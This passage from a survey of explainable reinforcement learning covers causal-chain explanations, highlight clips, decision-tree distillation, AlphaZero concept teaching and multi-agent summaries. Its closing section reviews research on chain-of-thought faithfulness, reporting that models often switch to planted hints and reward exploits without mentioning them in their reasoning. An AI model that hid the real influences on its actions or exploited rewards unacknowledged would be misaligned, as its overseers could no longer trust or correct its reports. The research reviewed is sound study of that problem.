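A causal-chain explanation follows the effects of an action until they reach a reward. It requires a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the taxi, the graph might contain this chain:

route → pedestrians nearby → hard braking → risk and comfort

Each arrow has an equation, which researchers fit to records of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the taxi would pass ten pedestrians on the shortcut and one on the ring road, and it brakes hard for one pedestrian in five. On average, it would brake hard twice on the shortcut and 0.2 times on the ring road. Researchers can explain why the taxi took the ring road by following the chain for that action. To explain why it didn't take the shortcut, they also calculate the values for the shortcut and report where the two differ. In this example, the taxi would pass more pedestrians on the shortcut and so brake hard more often,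 which would increase risk and reduce comfort.

Real chains can be much longer, and listing every link would overwhelm people. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore keeps only the first variable in the chain, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves.

The explanation depends on the accuracy of the graph. An expert who draws it may leave out an arrow or include a false one, and the explanation will sound just as reasonable. Even a correct graph may describe how the world works rather than what the agent has learned. The taxi might avoid the shortcut because it once had a run of bad luck there. The chain about pedestrians would then be true of the street but would not explain the taxi's decision.

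Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also object, in *CausalXRL*, that earlier models tie every arrow to a particular action. In a strategy game, where each type of unit has a fixed job, this produces explanations such as "attacking units destroy the enemy's base", which any spectator can see. They instead look for causal links among quantities chosen by experts, such as the number of workers on each side. For each direction of each pair, they estimate how much one quantity changes the other when the rest stay the same, which takes 90 estimates for ten quantities. They draw an arrow only if at least about 97.5% of the estimated effects in the sample have the same sign.

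The method draws this graph automatically, but experts still have to include every relevant quantity. If they omit one that affects two others, the method can draw a false arrow between those two. The researchers report that the graphs predict behaviour accurately in four test environments. Their evidence about people is limited to an exploratory study in which experts said they found the tool useful.

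### Rules copied from behaviour

All of these methods need access to the agent or a way to run it in altered situations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses only records of what the agent saw and did. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then takes the sequence of yes-or-no tests the tree applies in the current situation. A language model turns these tests into an explanation in ordinary English.

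They tested whether the explanations were true on simulated search-and-rescue robots, whose strategies they had programmed themselves and therefore knew. Some robots removed rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The hardest cases were those where both strategies led to the same next move. For robots that explored first, an expert judged that the explanations based on the tree identified the strategy in 90% of these cases. When GPT-4 received only examples of the robot's behaviour instead of the tree's tests, it identified the strategy in none of them. It tended to infer from the rescue setting that the robot was trying to rescue someone.

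Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, and newer models may do better. Still, the error is a clear example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The tree doesn't remove this risk entirely, because it copies the agent's behaviour and may reach the same choices by different rules.

### How well people predict the agent

In an early controlled experiment, Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions. They divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. In each of 14 situations, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

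The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Overall, participants who saw reward bars also did significantly better than those who did not, but the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Only eight participants noticed the agent's paranoia, and all of them had seen the bars.

Predictions followed a different pattern. The best group varied from one situation to the next, and no group improved over time. In three situations, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to consider every map and bar, while those without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which were sometimes right. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

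There is less evidence on saliency maps alone, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pacman's moves no better with maps that highlighted objects than with plain screenshots.

Predicting the agent's next action is a convenient test of an explanation, but *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists several weaknesses. Many actions are easy to guess without an explanation. An agent may need thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting one of them shows little about its plan. The test also rules out explanations that mention the next action, although users may need that information. Because many actions are easy to guess, some results are hard to interpret. For example, people who had seen the counterfactuals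 in *RACCER* predicted actions with 76% accuracy, but this figure doesn't by itself show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions for each kind. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

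| Explanation | Goals identified | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose, since only that agent had negative rewards. The saliency maps systematically misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen viewers consider important for a given goal differ from those the networks use.

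The study had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so its results can be compared with guessing but not with simply watching. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and each person answered only four questions per method. The question about goals also favours explanations that look ahead. A saliency map that is useless for finding a goal might still help an engineer notice that an agent ignores an object.

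Some explanations have improved understanding considerably. Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to find out why a robot in a video game failed to make coffee after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene the robot had needed. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People who saw the generated pictures found the cause in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the others, and needed no more time.

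The study's design helped the explanations, because the researchers deliberately trained each robot in one unchanging layout so that it would fail easily. A picture of what the robot expected was therefore probably close to a picture of that layout, and people may have found the cause partly by spotting how the layout where it failed differed from the picture. The effect was also uneven. When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, only 27% of people with pictures found it, compared with 3% of those without. The study did not test whether people could use what they had learned to change the robot's behaviour.

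Correcting an agent may be harder than understanding one of its failures. In *ACTER* (2024), 60 people saw how an agent had failed. Some learned only which earlier action to change, while others also learned what the agent should have done instead. The extra information did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures in new cases. *ACTER* notes that the task required reasoning about long chains of events.

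Zhang and colleagues tested next-action predictions with 29 participants, who predicted a rescue robot's move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, enough to raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 80%. Explanations by a human expert did not differ significantly from these. The odds with the tree-based explanations were also 14 times as high as with explanations written from examples of behaviour, and 18 times as high as with a plain list of the tree's rules. These ratios suggest that both weaker kinds left people worse at predicting than no explanation did, although the researchers did not set out to test this. The plain list contained the same rules as the tree-based explanations, so the wording mattered a great deal.

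### Satisfaction and correct prediction

Towers and colleagues found almost no relation between how people rated an explanation and how well they used it. Participants rated their understanding nearly as high for the description of the next action as for the video, although the video led to almost twice as many correct answers. The display of expected rewards received the lowest ratings but came second in accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, and very confident participants did worse than chance with the next-action description.

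Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no significant preference between the explanations based on the tree and those based on examples of behaviour, although the two differed greatly in usefulness. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the robot's strategy but had liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other robot. Participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, which were about equally useful. They also could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements, so asking users to watch for errors would not protect them much.

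*HiBRIDGE* (2026) found a similar split between preference and prediction in a study of a robot that talks with groups of people. Participants preferred explanations arranged in levels to a flat list when they saw both side by side, but neither format made them better at predicting the robot's decisions.

Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. The generated pictures in Singh and colleagues' study also raised satisfaction and trust and lowered reported mental effort. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) listed the missing conditions to explain why a team of agents had not completed a task. People who read these explanations answered more prediction questions correctly and rated the explanations higher than the alternative. In both studies, the explanation gave a specific fact needed to answer the question, which may be why people could tell it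 had helped. A designer still can't tell from high ratings alone whether users have learned anything.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred short contrastive answers to full ones and that the short answers increased trust and perceived understanding. But explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation, and in some situations the full explanation led to lower ratings than giving none, even though its reasons came directly from the agent's own plans.

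## Showing how an agent behaves overall

To predict an agent's future decisions, people need an account of its whole policy. Learning why a robot taxi avoided a school this morning doesn't tell a passenger how it will drive in fog tomorrow. But for most agents, a complete account would be far too long. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained Pacman agents that take in 28,224 numbers at every step, and nobody could list what such an agent does for every combination of them.

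Researchers have to leave out most of an agent's policy when they explain its overall behaviour. Some show a few clips of the agent at work, some imitate its behaviour with rules that people can read, and some teach people the ideas behind its choices.

### Choosing which moments to show

Most of a taxi's driving is uneventful, so a clip picked at random will probably show an ordinary road. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm from 2018, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a situation as the highest Q-value in that situation minus the lowest:

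I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the taxi has three possible actions, with these Q-values:

| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Change lanes | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | −8.4 | −8.0 | −8.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian steps out | −9 | −60 | −15 | 51 |

A summary with room for one clip would show the pedestrian. The rule measures how much the agent's choice affects the outcome, so if a crash had become unavoidable and every action were worth −60, the importance would be 0 even though the outcome is bad.

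The algorithm runs the agent through many simulated games and keeps a fixed number of moments as a summary. When a new moment is more important than the least important one in the summary, the algorithm swaps them. It also saves the steps before and after each moment, because a single moment, such as one second of driving, means little without context. In the first experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 steps, drawn from 50 games.

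The five most important moments may all show nearly the same emergency. To avoid this repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. A less important moment can then stay in the summary because it is unlike the others.

Huber and colleagues summarise two early experiments, with 40 and 48 people, who watched clips of two Ms. Pacman agents trained for different lengths of time and chose the better player. People chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play, and even more often with the variant when comparing the pair closest in ability. HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, used it as the baseline for a user study.

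### How accurate clips can mislead

A viewer who sees five emergency stops in a row may conclude that the taxi brakes all the time. In Huber and colleagues' study, a summary covered about 1% of the recorded play and gave no indication of what the rest looked like.

Important moments may also come too late to reveal a strategy. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the rule to a small version of Pacman and found that the important situations were those right beside the food. Eating the food or turning away makes a large difference there, but the right choice is obvious to almost everyone. The rule omits the many smaller choices that make up the route to the food.

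According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), summaries of two agents can look alike even when one is far more capable, because both may act the same way at the most important moments. The paper proposes a method to help people tell two policies apart, much as Solomon and colleagues' high-contrast boards did for an agent before and after an update. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips as typical of an agent's best performance and adds other criteria so that viewers can also learn the agent's limitations.

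A more basic problem is that importance comes from the agent's own Q-values. If the taxi never learned that running a red light is dangerous, its Q-values for stopping and for driving on will be close. The junction will then have low importance, and the summary will probably omit it, even though a partner needs to know about this blind spot.

The lowest Q-value can also be meaningless. Huber and colleagues' agents had nine joystick actions, some of which did nearly the same thing, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions, whose Q-values could be arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest, instead of the lowest, which in the taxi example gives 0.1 for the empty road and 6 for the pedestrian. But this rule can miss emergencies that have two good solutions. If changing lanes were as good as braking, the importance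 of the pedestrian situation would fall to 0, although driving on would still be worth −60.

### Clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues tested whether adding saliency maps to the clips helps people understand an agent. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one for the ordinary game score, one only for eating power pills, and one for the score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

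The 133 participants, recruited online, were divided into four groups. Two groups saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected, and two saw clips sampled at random, which made common situations more likely to appear. One group in each pair also saw green saliency maps laid over the video.

Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that were most important for its decisions. They gained points for objects that the researchers had judged relevant and lost points for others. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a small bonus if they chose the higher-scoring agent.

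| What people saw | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Guessing would pick the better agent half the time, so the random clips alone barely helped people choose. Important clips significantly improved the object scores, with or without maps. They also significantly improved the choice of agent when there were no maps, but the difference between 65% and 71% was not significant.

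Adding maps made no significant difference to either task. Among people who saw important clips, the result closest to significance was for written descriptions of strategy, where the average score was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents responded mainly to the area around Pacman, while people with important clips more often identified what the agents were trying to achieve. The two kinds of explanation may well complement each other, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

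The maps were hard to use. Most participants never mentioned them when giving reasons for their answers. In pilot studies, some people took attention spread across the board as a sign of a careful player, when the agent had not yet learned where to look. The maps also hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain, although they passed the minimal check of faithfulness by changing when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

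Neither task asked people to predict what an agent would do next. Huber and colleagues cite earlier studies that did. Those studies showed people clips chosen so that a simple computer model of a learner could reconstruct the agent's policy from them. People predicted better when the model generalised from examples the way they did. But people seem to generalise differently in different settings, so no single model of a viewer will suit every setting.

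### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree gives a general rule, which viewers of clips have to work out for themselves. For the taxi, the first test might be whether a pedestrian is within ten metres. If so, the action is "brake". If not, the next test might be whether the car ahead is slower, and so on until the tree reaches an action. Training such a tree to copy an agent, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues did with rescue robots, is called distillation.

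Training the tree starts with a record of each situation the original agent met and the action it took. An algorithm searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates situations in which the agent acted differently, then repeats the search within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.

A tree trained only on this recording often fails when it has to act. If it steers slightly too late, it drifts toward the kerb, where the original agent never drove, so the recording contains no examples of how to recover. Researchers usually fix this by letting the tree drive, recording the situations it gets into, and checking which action the original agent would take in each one. They add these actions to the data, train a new tree, and repeat. Some versions give extra weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm, using nearly the same gap between Q-values as HIGHLIGHTS.

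To measure agreement, researchers count how often the decision tree and the original agent choose the same action in situations not used in training. The result depends on where those situations come from, because a tree may agree well with the original agent on the roads that agent drives but poorly on roads the tree reaches through its own mistakes.

A tree can agree with the taxi 95% of the time and still make dangerous mistakes. If the taxi brakes in 3% of situations, a tree that never brakes but copies everything else agrees 97% of the time. Adding up the Q-value lost by the tree's choices is more informative. Suppose two trees each disagree with the taxi in 50 of 1,000 situations, so both have 95% agreement. The first tree's action is worse by only 0.1 each time, for a total loss of 5. The second does the same 49 times but once drives on when a pedestrian steps out, which loses 51 and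 brings the total to 55.9.

Small disagreements also accumulate. If they occurred at random, a tree with 95% agreement would match the original through 20 decisions in a row only about 36% of the time. After the first mismatch, the tree and the original may face different situations, and the tree predicts less accurately where the original will end up.

Even a decision tree that matches all the network's decisions in the data may follow different rules. If every school in the data has a speed-limit sign outside, the tree may check for the sign while the network responds to children. Their decisions will match until the taxi reaches a street with a sign but no children, or children but no sign.

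Engineers can usually make a decision tree match the agent more often by allowing a bigger tree, but each extra level of questions can double the number of endings. Four levels allow 16 endings, which someone could study in a few minutes, and ten allow 1,024. The questions must also be about things people can name. Huber and colleagues raise the same problem for logical rules that describe when an agent takes an action. Such rules require a description of the situation that users understand, which agents trained on raw images may not provide.

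Designers can also discard the network and use the tree to choose the agent's actions, so the two no longer need to match. Some researchers have done this when building teammates for people. The main concern is then how much the change reduces performance.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

A strong agent may choose well for reasons that people have no words for, and such reasons are hard to convey through clips or rules. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many familiar chess concepts correspond to patterns in its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack, and then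 tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction v in the network's activations z, along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

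The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there were only two activations, with values (5, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 4) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0) fits because 5 is more than 3, and (0, −1) fits because −1 is more than −4. A second rejected line with values (2, 0) rules out (0, −1), which gives −1 for the preferred line and 0 for the rejected one, while (1, 0) still fits. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off at several points. Among the directions that fit, they looked for one with few non-zero entries by minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

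To find advanced concepts, researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

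The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on its own games and on grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each collection. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A concept that passes is rare in the network's representation of the sampled human games, but people may still know it.

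Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

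| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper puts the fourth player's gain at 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

In one of the puzzles, White can move a bishop to a good central square at once, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that central square. This weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterward. The researchers admit that it is not obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common.

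Together the players solved 13 puzzles before the lessons and 24 after them. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles spread this way across the concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

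The bigger weakness is that all four players received the lessons, so there was no comparison group to show how scores would have changed without them. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, chance matters a great deal. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's lines may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Lessons built from random AlphaZero positions would have tested this. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters, and they describe the human result as a proof of concept.

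### Teams of agents without central control

A team of agents is harder to predict when no central program directs it. In a decentralised team, each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, so even a complete account of every agent may not show who will help whom, or in what order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng use records of what such a team did to summarise its behaviour and answer questions about it.

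Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then lifts a beam. Robot 2 puts out a fire, lifts the same beam together with robot 1, and then treats a victim. Robot 3 delivers supplies. Each robot's record gives the order of its own tasks but no shared clock. The method merges the records into a diagram with one node per task, labelled with the robots that did it, and arrows for the known order:

rubble → beam, fire → beam, beam → victim

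The rubble and the fire have no arrow between them, because either could have come first. The supplies are not connected to any other task. The method deletes arrows that other arrows already imply, which keeps the diagram small.

Users can then ask three kinds of question. To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the beam?", the method compares the points in many simulated runs where they lift it with the points where they don't, and finds the shortest logical formula that separates the two. If the order of a task is unknown, the answer includes that task as a possibility. In this example, the robots must first clear the rubble and put out the fire, and may also need to deliver the supplies. To answer "Why don't they lift the beam when they have only cleared the rubble?", the method gives the conditions that are still missing. To answer "What do they do after lifting the beam?", it says that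 they treat the victim and possibly deliver the supplies.

The records don't justify the word "must" in these answers. If the robots always clear the rubble first just because it is nearer, the method will wrongly report that they have to clear it first. This makes little difference when predicting what the team will do in familiar conditions, but it could mislead an operator who has to rearrange the tasks.

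Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries with 20 people, who answered six questions using the summaries and six using a baseline that showed a separate flowchart for each robot. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. People answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. Although they learned their scores before rating the two methods, they rated the summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

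A second study, with 21 people, tested the answers to questions in a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person made two predictions per kind of question with each method. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers for all three kinds, and the differences were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations. This time they also rated the new method higher on all seven qualities.

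The choice of baseline partly explains the size of these effects. The baseline applied a single-agent method to each robot separately and merged the results, so it could not express uncertainty about order and often missed how the robots' tasks depended on one another. Neither study included participants who received no explanation. Most participants were young adults recruited through university mailing lists rather than people who manage robots.

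Larger teams may be harder to explain. In a simulated rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, each of 100 runs produced a different diagram, so no single diagram was typical of the team. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the agents worked so independently that the answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that the method could state for certain.

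## When language-model agents explain themselves

The taxis, robots and game players of the last two sections cannot describe their own choices, so researchers have to do it for them. An agent built on a language model can state its reasons in ordinary English, but those reasons may not have produced the action.

Suppose a language-model agent has to book a courier for a fragile parcel. It writes "Courier B has fewer breakages" and books B. The next day the dispatcher asks why, and the agent answers that B was also cheaper. Both statements are true, but B's listing also had a "staff favourite" badge, which the agent never mentioned. If the agent would have booked courier A without the badge, both explanations leave out a deciding factor.

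### Reasons before, after and inside

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it acts. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. The words "fewer breakages" are therefore part of the input when the model makes the booking, and they can affect which option it books. But the badge may have determined the choice before the model wrote anything, in which case the model would have booked B whatever reasoning it wrote.

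If an agent makes a booking and explains it the next day, the explanation cannot have caused the booking. It can still be accurate, because the same weights produced both the choice and the explanation, and the model may be able to use some of the same information. It may also be a guess that any reader could make from the record of the booking. Asking for reasons in advance avoids the delay but may change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to evidence that asking models to explain their predictions changes the accuracy of those predictions.

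Researchers can also use a separate method to read the model's activations while it is choosing, without affecting the booking. The activations themselves might affect the booking, and researchers can test this by changing them and checking whether the booking changes.

Most tests so far concern the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways in which it can fail to match the model's computation. The model may justify an answer it has already reached, which researchers test for by planting a hint. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation, and altering the reasoning helps to detect this. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see, in which case rewording the text should make the model do worse. No single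 test detects all of these failures.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They ignore questions where the answer doesn't change, because there is no sign that the hint affected it.

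Some answers that switch when a hint is added would have switched without it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models change their answers about 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or small differences in the prompt, while its hints switched about 10% to 30% of reasoning models' answers. Leaving a hint out of the reasoning is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect on the answer.

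A small example shows how to correct for this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose the first time. With the hints, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the other two. The hint can't explain those 40, so about 20 answers per option probably move by chance. That leaves about 180 switches caused by the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of the 200 cases, then

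uncorrected rate = 90 / 200 = 45%

corrected rate = 90 / (200 − 20) = 50%

The corrected rate assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the switch is due to chance. If it mentioned the hint in all 20 of those cases, it would mention it in only 70 of the 180 switches the hint caused, or 39%. The correction matters most for weak hints. If only 40 answers switched and 20 of those switches were due to chance, the uncorrected rate could be half the true one.

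### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models on multiple-choice questions using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of completeness. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

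Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting changes from one kind that only reordered the options. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

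| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
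| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the highest acknowledgment rate under the phrase search and the second-lowest under the judge. This is probably because a model can mention the professor and then argue as if it had reached the answer independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning relies on the professor may not. Any single figure for how often models acknowledge hints therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment.

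Young counts every switch to the hinted answer, including any that happened by chance. This should matter most for the earlier-conversation hint, which switched only about 11% of answers. If 2% of answers would have switched to the hinted answer anyway, its corrected rate would be about 44% instead of 35.5%, which would still be the lowest of the five.

As judged by Sonnet, individual models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young gives several likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have changed. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

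Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the hint's purpose. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A partner might therefore learn less from an agent's explanation when the agent is right than when it is wrong.

Many users never see the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, such as preventing competitors from training on it. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A keyword search is crude, but a gap this large suggests that someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of what is mentioned in the reasoning.

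### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any account in words has to leave things out. When they ran hint tests on three small models, the reasoning did not mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. They then applied other tests to that reasoning.

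One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. Another test adjusted the model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts on which this test could be run contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma-3-4B did comparatively well on the first test and badly on the second, so these tests do not always agree either.

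Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Suppose the courier agent sees the badge and writes three sentences praising B's packaging. If we gave the agent those sentences with a listing that has no badge, it might still book B. The sentences would then be helping to cause the booking, even though the agent wrote them because of the badge.

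These findings show that reasoning can help produce an agent's action even when it omits a hint. But such reasoning can still mislead a reader about why the agent acted. The dispatcher would conclude that the agent had compared the couriers' packaging and would not suspect that the badge had influenced it.

Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 answers was close to 90%. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would do about as well, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89, and a user normally sees only one answer. For the two other models, the chance stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference in any of the three models.

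### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The hint test checks for one known influence, while counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed this measure for language models. Under it, an explanation should let a reader predict the model's answers to new questions, and those predictions should match the model's actual answers.

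If the courier agent explains that it chose B because B has fewer breakages, a reader might predict that the agent would choose A if A had fewer. The researcher then tests the prediction by changing the breakage figures and running the agent again. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation added.

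Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

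Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. A typical question was whether a patient has heart disease, and the changed question described a real patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. Five other language models predicted how the tested model would answer the changed question. Explanations improved these predictions for every model, with average gains from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

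Part of the remaining error arose because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, which nobody can predict perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the highest gain any explanation could have achieved was 77.8%, and the measured gain was 35.6%.

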